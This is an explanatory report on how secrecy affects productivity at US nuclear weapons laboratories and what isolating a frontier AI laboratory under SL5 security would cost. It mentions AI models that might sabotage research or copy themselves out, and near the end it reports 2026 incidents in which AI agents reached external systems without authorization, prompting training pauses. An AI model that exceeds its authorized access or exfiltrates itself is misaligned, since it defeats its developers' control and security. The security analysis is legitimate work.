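Security measures can also upset people who have had a clearance for years. After the Wen Ho Lee investigation and the disappearance of the two hard drives, Congress required polygraph (lie detector) tests for about 5,000 more employees at the weapons laboratories, according to AIP's *Report Finds Declining Morale at Nuclear Weapons Lab* (2000). Baker and Hamilton found badly damaged morale at Los Alamos and strong opposition to the tests among its scientists, on both philosophical and scientific grounds. They warned that the ability to attract and retain top talent was at "serious risk".

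When so many employees are tested, even a low error rate puts many innocent people under suspicion. A polygraph that wrongly flagged 1 percent of 5,000 honest employees would flag 50. Some might resign or lose access to their work, and colleagues who saw this might also look for other jobs.

The warning was a judgement based on interviews, without counts of applications, refused offers or resignations. A later GAO review found in February 2005 that NNSA's contractors were generally effective at recruiting and retaining people with critical skills, which gives some reason to doubt that the damage lasted. But it also found that almost 40 percent of those people would be at or near retirement age by 2015.

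This is only weak evidence that the polygraphs did no harm. By 2005 the technology industry had been through a severe slump, which would have made a laboratory job more attractive regardless of the tests. GAO's finding also covered every critical skill, so a loss of computing researchers might not show up in it.

### How many people leave?

More recent figures are better than the committee's worries suggest. GAO examined six contractors that run seven NNSA sites, including the three weapons laboratories, and employ about 55,000 people. The share of employees who left each year ranged from 5.3 percent to over 12 percent between fiscal 2018 and 2023. It peaked in 2021 and 2022, when record numbers of Americans were quitting their jobs, and fell after NNSA allowed a mid-year pay rise. Retirements accounted for a quarter to more than half of departures.

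Recruitment also went fairly well. Candidates accepted between 80 and 93 percent of job offers, and NNSA regards a rate near 80 percent as good. The six sites that tracked staffing levels always reached at least 93 percent of planned levels, and the seventh met its hiring goals. Even so, officials at three sites said this had taken considerable effort.

These figures are weak evidence about computing researchers in particular, because GAO counted everyone from physicists to production workers. The contractors did report trouble filling some science and engineering jobs. The figures would also leave out people who never applied, so a programmer who stays away because they won't take a random drug test or give up publishing isn't counted as a refused offer. The contractors also write their own staffing plans and can revise them during the year, so a site can meet its plan without hiring the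 people it most wanted.

Separation rates also don't establish that the weapons laboratories keep staff far better than private companies do. Total yearly separations in professional and business services were 58 to 65 percent over the same period, but those figures include seasonal and short-term workers. When one NNSA contractor included its temporary employees, its rate more than doubled to about 25 percent.

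The figures also don't show how many people left because of secrecy. Contractors survey departing employees, but NNSA did not collect the results. It did not know how long its contractors took to fill particular jobs, either. GAO recommended that NNSA work out what information it needed, and NNSA agreed.

### Would an open laboratory have the same trouble?

If classification causes the difficulty, open laboratories should find it easier to hire similar people. Pay is a problem for both kinds of laboratory. All six contractors told GAO they had trouble matching what other employers offered. The National Academies committee quoted an estimate that a strong new computer science graduate regularly gets a package worth more than $300,000 a year from a large internet company, and that a senior engineer's package can reach seven figures.

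That estimate comes from a 2020 report on the DOE Office of Science's computing research program, which funds mostly open work and has no weapons mission. According to the report, industry paid many times what the national laboratories could. Open research was therefore losing people to the same companies, and declassifying all of Livermore's work would not close the pay gap.

Government control of pay also makes researchers harder to hire and keep, whether or not their work is classified. NNSA's guidance lists more than 40 kinds of personnel decision that need its review or approval, and up to nine officials or offices outside its contractor personnel branch may have to look at a request. One site had to ask permission to offer paid paternity leave. A contractor said an answer on pay and benefits could take three to six months, by which time a candidate may well have accepted another job.

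Location also affects hiring and retention. Two contractors said their sites were remote or expensive to live in, and another mentioned local crime and schools. *NNSA could improve workforce retention through commuter reimbursement, GAO says* (Rorie, 2025) reports that GAO thought paying commuting costs could help with recruitment and retention. Secrecy plays some part in this, because the Army chose Los Alamos in 1942 partly for its isolation.

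Classified work also limits remote working, since nobody can take a classified terminal home. Two of the six contractors said this put them at a disadvantage. But nearly 4,000 of Sandia's roughly 14,000 employees had an agreement to work remotely at least some of the time, so the restriction doesn't affect everyone.

The citizenship rule is the clearest way classification itself makes hiring harder. Suppose 100 new PhDs have the skills a laboratory needs, 40 of them are US citizens, and industry hires three quarters of both the citizens and the noncitizens. An open laboratory that can hire anyone has 25 candidates left, while a classified program has 10. Industry hiring shrinks both pools, but the citizenship rule still excludes 60 percent of the remaining candidates.

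The shortage of American graduates would matter much less to a laboratory that could fill its jobs from abroad. The shortage's effect is therefore partly due to secrecy, through the citizenship rule, and the committee's list of causes may understate how much classification matters.

A direct comparison would be more convincing than this arithmetic. GAO found that attrition at NNSA's contractors was similar to attrition among federal employees, both at DOE and across the government, but it did not compare the weapons laboratories with DOE's open ones. Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory would make a good pair, since both recruit in the San Francisco Bay Area and run large scientific computers, but Berkeley does no classified work. If Livermore took longer to hire computing researchers than Berkeley did, or lost them sooner, classification would be a likely reason.

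### Why people come and stay

Some researchers want to work on nuclear weapons because they consider the work important. The 2020 Office of Science report argued that an employer that can't offer the highest pay has to compete on mission and culture. The National Academies committee said people also stay for hard problems, talented colleagues and a reasonable balance between work and home. It thought DOE could double the Computational Science Graduate Fellowship without lowering its quality, because far more good candidates apply than the program can accept. But the fellowship covers all of scientific computing, so its popularity does not show that students want classified jobs.

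The laboratories' computers also attract researchers. *National Nuclear Security Administration Cannot Continue With 'Business as Usual'* (Blatt, 2023) quotes the committee's chair, Kathy Yelick, as saying that high-end computers and expertise made the laboratories "a critical national resource". The same news release lists greater resources among the things industry can offer. El Capitan is therefore likely to attract researchers who want to simulate physics at the largest scale, but it is less attractive to those who want to train AI models.

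Job security is harder to judge. NNSA linked a drop in departures at three sites in fiscal 2020 to economic uncertainty during the pandemic, which suggests that people value a laboratory job more when other jobs look risky. But the project to prepare software for exascale machines ended in 2024, and the committee had warned that uncertainty about later funding was a significant risk to recruiting and retaining computing staff.

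Low attrition may also reflect a lack of alternatives. Much of the work requires direct experience in the weapons complex, and a physicist who has spent ten years writing classified papers has few publications to show a university. But other employers may want her clearance. ClearanceJobs puts the wait for a new Top Secret clearance in the defense industry at 243 days, so a defense contractor could save about eight months by hiring someone who already has one.

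## How do the weapons laboratories keep these costs down?

The weapons laboratories need clearances and the air gap, so they limit the burden mainly by doing as much work as possible in the open and moving only what must be secret onto the classified network. A physicist might develop a turbulence model on an open machine, with software from the internet and advice from colleagues abroad, and then take the finished code into the classified network to simulate a warhead.

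The time saved depends on how much of the work can be done outside the air gap. Suppose every task takes 50 percent longer inside it. A project that is entirely classified then takes 50 percent longer, but one that does four-fifths of its work outside takes only 10 percent longer, plus the time needed to move the code inside.

### Open first, classified later

Livermore applies this method to entire supercomputers. It installed Sequoia, an IBM machine, in early 2012 and first used it for unclassified science. NNSA announced on 17 April 2013 that Sequoia had completed its move to classified work, so the unclassified period lasted a little over a year. According to R&D World's *NNSA Sequoia Supercomputer Transitions to Classified Work* (2013), NNSA researchers and IBM computer scientists used this time to fix bugs and optimize the system.

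All three weapons laboratories took part. Los Alamos simulated turbulence, Sandia studied the metal tantalum, and Livermore modeled powerful lasers hitting dense plasma, using all 1,572,864 of Sequoia's processor cores. No earlier machine had more than a million cores, so these runs tested the system at a size new to everyone. Livermore and IBM also simulated the electrical signals in a human heart, using techniques that were useful for national security codes.

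El Capitan also ran on an open network before its planned move to the classified facility. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) reports that the last computing hardware arrived in May 2024. Administrators got access in June, and the first users followed on Livermore's open network. *El Capitan Systems* (England, Tomaschke and Futral, 2025) gives 17 March 2025 as the date the move was due to start, so the open period would have lasted about nine months.

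Much of the debugging concerned the software that runs the machine:

- El Capitan was the first of NNSA's flagship-class machines to use TOSS, an operating system that the three laboratories share. The TOSS team had to add support for new AMD processors and a new internal network.
- Flux decides which jobs run on which processors. Its developers scaled it up to the full machine and improved how it detects faulty hardware and takes it out of service.
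- Spindle helps large programs start. If thousands of computers look for the same files at once, they can overwhelm the shared storage and slow down everyone else. Spindle copies the files to storage near the processors instead. El Capitan was the first system to run it by default, so it had to work with many kinds of program.

Before the move, Livermore also had to show that at least three unclassified codes from the weapons program ran on El Capitan. One of them, Ares, simulated fluids mixing on a grid of 97.5 billion zones. It had four times the throughput it had on Sierra, an older Livermore supercomputer, with half as many nodes (the individual computers that make up the machine).

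| | Sequoia | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | early 2012 | March–May 2024 |
| Open period | a little over a year | about nine months |
| Classified work | move complete by April 2013 | move from March 2025, regular use planned for September 2025 |
| Unclassified companion | Vulcan, a quarter of the speed | Tuolumne, a tenth of the size |

The open period still left some work for the classified side. England and colleagues warned users that El Capitan's main file system would start empty after the move. Staff then had to check that the machine still worked, and to adapt and validate the three laboratories' codes. Some classified users were running jobs by the summer, but Livermore had allowed about six months between the move and regular production.

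An open period also keeps classified users off the newest machine. NNSA has bought a leading system roughly every five to six years, according to a National Academies passage quoted in The Next Platform's *Nuclear Weapons Drove Supercomputing, And May Now Drive It Into The Clouds*. El Capitan's nine-month open period was 12 to 15 percent of that interval. But any new supercomputer needs testing, and The Register (2012) refers to a six-month shakedown period at the weapons laboratories. If El Capitan needed six months of testing anyway, the open period delayed classified users by about three months. The delay is probably worthwhile if outside engineers can fix problems in a day that would take a week behind the air gap.

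### A smaller machine stays outside

Livermore could in principle switch one supercomputer between open and classified work. The Defense Science Board (2009), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, warned that "swinging" a machine this way could expose a classified system to the internet. Sandia had done it for some time with careful safeguards, but several members of the board's task force thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

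Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory keeps a smaller machine of the same design as its classified one for unclassified work. After Sequoia moved to classified work, Vulcan remained available to companies and universities, and work on the heart simulation continued there. Livermore estimated that Vulcan would have ranked sixth among the world's supercomputers in November 2012. About 1.5 of its 5 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second) supported work with industry.

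Tuolumne now plays the same role for El Capitan. ScienceBlog's *El Capitan supercomputer dominates three global rankings* lists fusion research, earthquake modeling and drug discovery among Tuolumne's uses. Livermore also has three early-access machines, each with one rack of computing hardware. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Using El Capitan Systems* lists one on the open network, one on a restricted network and one in the classified facility. Programmers can therefore fix most hardware-related problems on the open network before they move their code to the classified facility.

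A companion machine reduces the tooling lag and the loss of outside help, and it gives new staff useful work while they wait for clearances. It does not help with a bug that appears only at El Capitan's full size or only with secret data. Live Science's *World's fastest supercomputer 'El Capitan' goes online* puts the cost of El Capitan at $600 million, so a companion a tenth of the size would cost about $60 million at the same price per processor.

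### Sharing the parts that aren't secret

Open-source system software lets the laboratories use the work of people without clearances. The National Academies committee noted that NNSA's classified codes depend on operating systems and libraries that others develop. TOSS, for example, is a version of Red Hat's Linux, and its developers work with Red Hat and the wider Linux community to adapt it to El Capitan's processors. If a university fixes a fault in Linux, Livermore can use the fix instead of having to find the fault itself.

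This mainly reduces the work of writing and maintaining tools. Importing each update is still slow, and staff behind the air gap still lack outside help.

A company that designs processors needs to know how weapons codes will use them, but most of its engineers are not allowed to see those codes. The laboratories can give them short programs, called proxy applications, that do similar calculations without the secret data. Livermore's acceptance tests for El Capitan included Quicksilver and Kripke, which calculate how particles move through matter, and PENNANT, which simulates fluids. Universities can study the same programs and publish faster ways of running them.

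A stand-in is useful only insofar as it resembles the real code. Suppose it represents calculations that take up 60 percent of a weapons code's running time, and a vendor makes those calculations twice as fast. The whole code then takes 70 percent as long to run, because the other 40 percent has not changed. If the secret part contains the real bottleneck, only cleared staff can find it.

The laboratories bring vendors and code teams together. Sandia Lab News describes a center, formally opened in early 2020, where Hewlett Packard Enterprise and AMD worked with all three laboratories on early machines. The companies and laboratories were assessing weapons-program codes for El Capitan four years before its hardware arrived, which gave them time to find problems while the design could still change.

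University partnerships bring in ideas and future staff. Under the Alliance program, university groups competed for grants to work on unclassified problems related to weapons physics, such as supernovae, turbulent flow and accidental fires. A major grant typically supported a large team for five years. The Defense Science Board reviewed the program and reported that methods passed both ways between the universities and the laboratories, and that the program trained many people in large-scale computing.

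This partly makes up for restricted collaboration and the small supply of specialists, but it leaves the citizenship rule in place. Other employers want the graduates too, and the board noted that the engine maker Pratt & Whitney sought students with this kind of experience.

Companies can also contribute ideas. Sandia and the tire maker Goodyear began a joint research agreement in 1993. Goodyear told the board that the agreement had cut its design-to-market time from three years to months, while Sandia became able to solve previously intractable weapons problems. The engineering calculations for tires and weapons evidently overlapped enough for both sides to benefit.

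The laboratories are also trying to make the work that has to stay inside the classified environment easier. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports the launch of a central computing hub on the Enterprise Secure Network, with Livermore as its main data center. The hub should reduce the need for each site to install the same tools separately, though Livermore's description gives no figure for the time saved.

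### Do the fast computers disprove a large penalty?

The weapons laboratories have had some of the best computers in the world, which we might not expect if classified work were very inefficient. Sequoia ranked first on the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, in June 2012. El Capitan held first place from November 2024 until June 2026, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*. LineShine, a Chinese machine, then overtook it, with 2.198 exaflops against 1.809 (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops). Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* reports the same order in November 2026. El Capitan is still about a third faster than Frontier, the fastest machine at one of DOE's open laboratories.

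The Defense Science Board's findings are stronger evidence than the rankings. Its task force held five meetings in 2008 and heard more than 70 briefings from NNSA, the laboratories, other agencies and industry. It concluded that NNSA's computing program was the largest contributor to US leadership in high-performance computing. Companies such as Boeing relied on government programs like this one to develop the technology, and adopted it a few years later. The board also credited the program with resolving significant problems in the stockpile, a result that is closer to a measure of useful research than a computer's speed is.

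The task force was not neutral, since one of its chairmen was a former director of Livermore and it recommended more money for the program. Even so, the laboratories could hardly have done all this if secrecy had made large software projects unworkable. This evidence counts against the most extreme estimates of the productivity penalty, but it can't distinguish a 10 percent loss from a 40 percent loss.

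One reason is that both machines reached the top of the list during their open periods. El Capitan ranked first four months before it moved to the classified network, and Sequoia had already dropped to second before it moved. Their rankings are therefore evidence of what NNSA and its vendors could build with most of the work in the open. Staff could still improve El Capitan's performance after the move, but its score on a standard test rose only 4 percent, from 1.742 to 1.809 exaflops.

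The test also times only one kind of arithmetic, and the board called the ranking "a very imperfect proxy" for the complex calculations that scientists run. Its example was Purple, Livermore's main machine for weapons simulations at the time. Purple was better for designing weapons than Blue Gene, another IBM machine, even though Blue Gene could rank higher. Purple had about 10,000 cores with 4 gigabytes of memory each, while Blue Gene had over 200,000 cores with less than half a gigabyte each.

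Even a computer that suits the work needs people to write its software. The board showed that Livermore and Los Alamos each had about 170 people working on the main weapons codes in 2002, and it projected about 70 each by 2010. The program's machines were at or near the top of the list for much of that period, so a laboratory can evidently have excellent hardware while its capacity for research shrinks.

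Budget cuts explain much of that decline, but security may have contributed. The board reported considerable anecdotal evidence that computational scientists were leaving for DOE's open science laboratories, partly because of dwindling resources and "in some measure" because of security and bureaucratic restrictions. This evidence comes closest to the missing comparison between open and classified employers, although the board did not report how many people left or how many left for each reason.

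### What large budgets can hide

Money can make up for lost productivity. If secrecy reduced a laboratory's output per dollar by 20 percent, a budget 25 percent larger would restore its total output, and an outsider who looked only at the results would see no penalty. NNSA could spend heavily because the government considered the work essential. The board found that most other users could not justify the cost of the largest machines and were satisfied with computers about a generation behind. The weapons laboratories' lead over these users therefore partly reflects greater need and funding.

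Vendors may also have covered some of the cost. The Next Platform estimates that American supercomputing centers have probably paid half of list price or less for decades, because manufacturers supported the mission and hoped to sell the technology elsewhere. If so, even NNSA's spending understates what its machines cost to develop.

This advantage is shrinking. The National Academies committee wrote that investment in cloud computing and AI now far exceeds DOE's supercomputing programs. In the last quarter of 2025, while El Capitan still led the TOP500, five American cloud companies owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing power. A laboratory competing with companies of similar means could not count on a larger budget to cover the cost of secrecy.

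### What has to stay secret

Weapons simulation suits this division of labor. The equations for moving fluids and particles are mostly public, and astrophysicists use many of them to study supernovae. The secrets are largely in the weapon designs, test records and some material properties. A programmer can develop a fluid code on Tuolumne without any of these, and a cleared colleague can add them later on El Capitan.

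The division works less well when the two parts affect each other. A code that passes every open test may fail on a real warhead design, and a stand-in program that imitates the real code too closely might reveal what the laboratory is trying to calculate. Some generic work also needs protection, such as the export-controlled atomic physics codes at Los Alamos.

The method therefore works only if the secret part of a project can be separated from the generic part, and the same condition determines whether AI training could be divided this way. People outside the air gap must be able to make useful progress without learning the secret, and their work must be safe to leave outside. If either condition fails, the laboratory has to move the generic work behind the air gap too and accept the delays.

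## Which of these costs would an isolated AI laboratory bear?

An AI laboratory could put only its model weights behind an air gap, or all of its research. The weapons laboratories' practice of working in the open first would help much more if it isolated only the weights, because a file of weights is easier to separate from other work than a training method is.

### What the security proposals isolate

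*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers a system could stop. A system at the highest level, SL5, could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. The report covers only the theft of weights. At SL5, RAND would keep the weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers, and would let nobody near the weights unsupervised. In 2024, RAND judged that no laboratory could yet reach SL5.

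The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in 2025, is turning this goal into engineering requirements. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), describes a design with two boundaries. The outer boundary encloses an air-gapped network for developing, training and using models internally, which can connect several buildings through encrypted links. Inside that network, "weight enclaves" hold the weights of the most sensitive models and every system that reads those weights directly.

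RAND has also studied how to protect "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026).

| | RAND, SL5 for weights | Thiergart and colleagues, SL5 draft | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, level 5 for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is isolated | Weights, except in customer service | Weights, training, experiments and internal use | The most protected ideas, and all work and conversation about them |
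| Who gets in | People under supervision; experts disagreed on how many | Staff in five vetting tiers, with only the top tier unescorted | Cleared staff, each limited to one top compartment |
| What crosses the boundary | Very little data | Screened data enters; hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave | Information carried by hand under set procedures |
| View of productivity | Higher levels require compromises; experts disagreed about their size | Speed of innovation has to continue | Work would change fundamentally |

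Full isolation means keeping a frontier model's training, experiments and weights on air-gapped systems that only vetted staff use. The Task Force's design is the closest of the three to this.

### Isolating weights or isolating research

Isolating only the weights would not affect most staff. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work in AI laboratories does not require direct access to a frontier model's full weights, so the extreme rules would affect only small groups. Someone who cleans training data or tests an idea on a small model could work as before.

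Ideas are harder to isolate than weights. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an employee could give away the attention mechanism, the idea behind most modern language models, in a casual conversation. Protecting ideas therefore means restricting what people say, where they travel and whom they work with. The RAND researchers expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for ideas than for weights. They suggest that a laboratory might reasonably protect its weights strongly and follow ordinary good practice for its ideas.

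A boundary around the weights can also interrupt a researcher's daily work. Thiergart and colleagues propose banning interactive coding inside weight enclaves and requiring staff to test and cryptographically sign all code before it runs there. Suppose a researcher studies what happens inside a model by changing a few lines of code, looking at the result and deciding what to change next. If she normally makes 20 changes a day and each now takes half a day to approve, she can make only two. She could submit 20 versions together, but then she couldn't use the first result to choose the second experiment.

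The rules are lighter in the rest of the air-gapped network, where experiments can run in confined environments before the code has passed full human review. A researcher who already has her code, data and computers inside could run thousands of small experiments without crossing either boundary. This is an advantage of a wide boundary over a narrow one, though many more people would need vetting.

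### Would staff lose more time?

An isolated AI laboratory would probably need escorts for some of its researchers, at least under the current draft of the rules from Thiergart and colleagues. They require every terminal on the air-gapped network to be in a hardened room, with two authorized people present at all times. Only people in the top vetting tier may enter without an escort. That tier is meant for custodians of the weights, but read literally, the rules would require someone who only runs small experiments to pass the same vetting or have an escort all day. If one escort could watch five researchers, the laboratory would need one more person for every five it admitted this way.

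This may be an oversight that a later version will fix. The draft calls itself preliminary and asks AI companies for evidence that might change the requirements.

Delays also matter more when the work comes in short pieces. A one-day review adds about 5 percent to a three-week weapons calculation but makes a two-hour AI experiment take 13 times as long. The researcher can run other experiments while she waits, and most experiments would not need a review if everything they used was already inside the laboratory. The loss depends on how often she needs something new from outside.

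Isolation could also prolong interruptions to large training runs. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, and it crashes at night. On an open system, an engineer might log in from home and restart it. If she first has to travel for an hour to a secure room, the idle chips cost the laboratory $200,000. Automatic restarts and a night shift would prevent some of these losses. But RAND expects a laboratory at SL5 to put security ahead of keeping systems running, and gives the example of a ban on connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

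### Tools and data

Tooling lag would probably slow an AI laboratory more than a weapons laboratory. Weapons codes last for decades, but AI researchers depend on software that changes much faster, including machine learning libraries, drivers for new chips and programs that spread a model across thousands of processors. A two-month delay to an update may hardly affect a stable simulation code, but it could leave AI researchers without a method that researchers outside already use. RAND's benchmark for SL5 would make this worse, since it allows only software from extremely reliable sources or from the laboratory itself.

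The hardware is more similar. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, describes how supercomputer design has influenced AI data centers. But an AI laboratory at SL5 might lack the current hardware that weapons laboratories often have on their classified systems. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them or physically attacks the chip. They note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for some of this protection. Manufacturers have to design such features into a chip before production, so a laboratory that insisted on them might have to wait years or use less capable chips.

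Isolation could also limit where a company trains its models. Under the draft, each weight enclave has to fit in one facility, and enclaves can't connect directly over a network, so staff would have to carry large transfers between them on encrypted drives. The draft suggests, speculatively, that some training could continue across several sites if couriers brought the updates together once a day. It accepts that training across distant sites may otherwise be infeasible.

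AI training also needs far more outside data than a weapons simulation does. Thiergart and colleagues would hold all incoming data in a separate staging area while software looked for material designed to corrupt a model. People would then check what the software flagged. If a laboratory imported a billion documents and the software flagged one in a thousand, reviewing the million flagged documents at one minute each would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of one person's work. The draft allows reviewers to check a sample instead, and checking one in 100 of the flagged documents would take about 167 hours. However, Thiergart and colleagues say that no current method reliably detects attacks by sophisticated adversaries, so the laboratory would have to do the screening without being able to depend on it.

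Some training tasks use the live internet. A model might learn to research a question by searching websites, or to use online services by trying them. Behind an air gap, engineers would have to build copies of the sites and services. A stored encyclopedia would work well enough, but an online shop is harder to copy because its stock, prices and layout change, and a model trained on the copy may do worse on the real one. A weapons laboratory doesn't have this problem because its simulations don't need to interact with the outside world.

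### Can generic code stay outside?

An AI laboratory that isolated only its weights could develop generic code in the open, as the weapons laboratories do. Its engineers could write training software outside, test it on small models, and take it into the enclave for the full run. This would protect the finished weights from theft but leave the method for training the model exposed.

If the training recipe is also secret, much less of the work can be done outside the isolated system. Most of the secrets in a weapons simulation are in the data, but in AI the secret may be in the code itself, such as a better way of training or of choosing data. A programmer can't test a secret training method on an open machine without copying the method onto it. A stand-in program would help outside engineers make the hardware faster, but the laboratory couldn't use it to find out whether the real method produces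 a better model.

The laboratory could still safely leave outsiders to work on operating systems, chip drivers, and general machine learning libraries, and to clean public data by known methods. It could also use published research. It is uncertain how much of the laboratory's total work this covers, and the share would vary from one company to another. For example, a laboratory with an unusual network for its chips might reveal something about its training method by asking outsiders to improve that network.

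The value of keeping an idea secret also fades sooner in AI. A warhead design can stay sensitive for decades, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some AI ideas give an advantage for only weeks before someone else discovers or surpasses them. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A laboratory could therefore release older methods to the open side and keep only the recent ones inside. But it would need people to decide what to release, and every release might help a competitor.

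### Collaboration inside and outside

An AI company might lose less outside criticism behind an air gap than a weapons laboratory does, because companies already keep many of their methods from competitors. Their researchers still learn from conferences, friends at other companies and public code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list publication reviews and strict travel policies at the two highest levels for protecting insights, and possibly on-site living quarters at level 5. These measures would cut off much of this informal contact.

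A single isolated AI laboratory would also have no counterpart to review its work, as Los Alamos and Livermore do for each other. Two AI companies could review each other's work only if they agreed to share secrets with a direct competitor, or if a government made them.

Compartments inside the laboratory could do more damage than the outer boundary. At the highest level, nobody could work in more than one of the top compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this particularly challenging for AI because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Suppose one group finds a better way to choose training data and another finds a better model design. The two might work badly together, and if nobody may see both, the laboratory might not find out until an expensive training run. Weapons designers also must combine different kinds of physics, but they usually know in advance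 which parts of a warhead affect each other.

A smaller obstacle is that the SL5 draft would ban cameras, microphones and video conferencing from the hardened rooms. Colleagues in San Francisco and at a distant data center could share files and messages over the air-gapped network, but they would have to leave their terminals to talk face to face.

### Hiring and keeping staff

AI companies would start with a pay advantage over the weapons laboratories. A frontier AI company can match most offers and could pay people extra to accept the restrictions.

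The larger problem is who could pass the vetting, especially if it required US citizenship, as a Q clearance does. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, said that AI companies have an extremely high proportion of technical staff who are not US citizens, some of them perhaps in critical positions. She guessed that about 70 percent of xAI's technical staff were East Asian. She called her numbers informal, and the figure does not show how many of those people were US citizens.

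AI Frontiers cites a broader measure, in which nearly half of top AI researchers came originally from China. This is also a poor guide to the number of staff an American laboratory would lose, because it is based on where researchers took their first degrees, covers a group much wider than the staff of US companies, and includes some people who have since become US citizens. Both figures suggest that the share of foreign nationals is large, but neither is a current count of citizenship at the leading laboratories, so they do not support any particular percentage.

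Thiergart and colleagues try to avoid the citizenship problem with private vetting. Staff would fill in a form modeled on the government's own, and those in the two highest tiers would also go through interviews. Thiergart and colleagues list the screening of non-US citizens as an open question and doubt that private vetting can stop a determined state. If a laboratory had to use government clearances instead, it might have to move its foreign staff to open work or lose them.

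A weapons laboratory mainly vets new staff each year, but an AI laboratory that switched to isolation would also have to vet its existing staff. The Task Force wants laboratories to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. At recent speeds, government clearances would take most or all of that time, even without a surge of applications from AI companies. A laboratory that wanted to be able to meet the six-month target would therefore have to start vetting people well before it knew whether it would need SL5.

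Some employees would probably leave. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead. The SL5 draft partly addresses this problem by allowing secure offices in cities to connect to distant data centers. But those offices would still have no windows or phones, and an AI researcher has more alternatives than a warhead designer. She could continue similar work at a competitor without such rules.

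### Losing customers

An AI company sells access to its models and spends some of the money on training the next ones. The weapons laboratories have no equivalent income, and Congress pays for El Capitan whether or not anyone outside uses it.

Full isolation would stop a company from selling access to its newest model over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues allow no publicly accessible systems on their air-gapped network. RAND makes an exception for models in production, but says that serving them at SL5 needs more research. Nevo explained to AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. Thiergart left open whether a model could serve users at all at SL5.

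A company could keep some income by selling an older or smaller model from outside the boundary, but customers might move to a competitor with a better model. The company would also learn less about its newest model, since users find faults and uses that developers missed.

Thiergart and colleagues expect sales to matter less over time. They mainly consider a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, and argue that this research would increasingly be its most valuable activity. They may be right in the long run, but the laboratory has to pay for chips and electricity in the meantime. A government could cover the cost, as it does for nuclear weapons. Without that support, lost income could slow the laboratory more than security procedures do, because it could afford fewer experiments.

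### AI systems as staff

AI systems could reduce several of these costs. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The figure is self-reported and covers only code, and people may still choose the research problems and judge the results. Even so, it suggests that an isolated laboratory could do much of its programming with far fewer vetted people than it would have needed two years earlier.

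A model doesn't need citizenship, a background investigation or housing. It can work at night in a room that engineers can't reach, and it can rewrite an unavailable software package instead of waiting for someone to import it. It could also sort incoming data for human reviewers. Each of these uses would ease a constraint that weapons laboratories have worked under for decades.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban AI coding assistants that run on outside computers at the two highest security levels. Researchers would then need access to the newest model inside the boundary. An AI laboratory that trained its own model inside would avoid a wait like the one Los Alamos had for o3. But it would lose access to competitors' models, and if one of them was better at programming, the isolated researchers could fall behind.

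The limit on data leaving a weight enclave could also restrict how many AI workers a laboratory can use. Suppose the weights are 2 terabytes and the laboratory wants stealing them to take at least a year. The limit would then be about 63,000 bytes a second. Models produce text in tokens, or pieces of words, of about 4 bytes each, so roughly 16,000 tokens could leave every second. If each AI worker produces 50 tokens a second, only about 320 could work at full speed at once.

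Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways around this. A model's reasoning, which is often much longer than its answer, could stay inside the enclave. If nine tenths of the output never left, the same limit would support about 3,200 workers. The model could also send out short plans for less capable models to carry out elsewhere on the air-gapped network. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits in 2024. Some thought the limits would stop theft with little effect on legitimate work, and others thought they would severely harm that work without stopping anyone. The growth of AI programming since then makes harm to legitimate work a more serious concern, because the limits would now affect more of what a laboratory does.

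AI workers also bring their own risks. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as an insider threat, though they leave specific defenses to later versions. An AI assistant that can read all of a laboratory's code might also reveal one compartment's secrets to someone in another. Preventing this would mean giving each compartment its own assistant with limited knowledge, so compartments would hinder AI workers much as they hinder people.

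### What the 2026 pauses cost

AI companies have not tried full isolation, but two of them restricted their own work in August and September 2026 after AI agents reached external computer systems without authorization during training or testing.

OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

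OpenAI went further in late September. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, with "tools" defined broadly. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, so the pause had no fixed end date.

The lengths of these pauses don't show how much progress the companies lost. Two weeks is about 4 percent of a year, but staff could work on other projects and the chips could run other jobs, much as Los Alamos scientists wrote papers during the 2004 stand-down. A pause might also set a team back by more than its length if the team had to repeat work afterward. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed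 within its authorized limits in internal tests, so that delay doesn't measure the progress lost to the training pauses.

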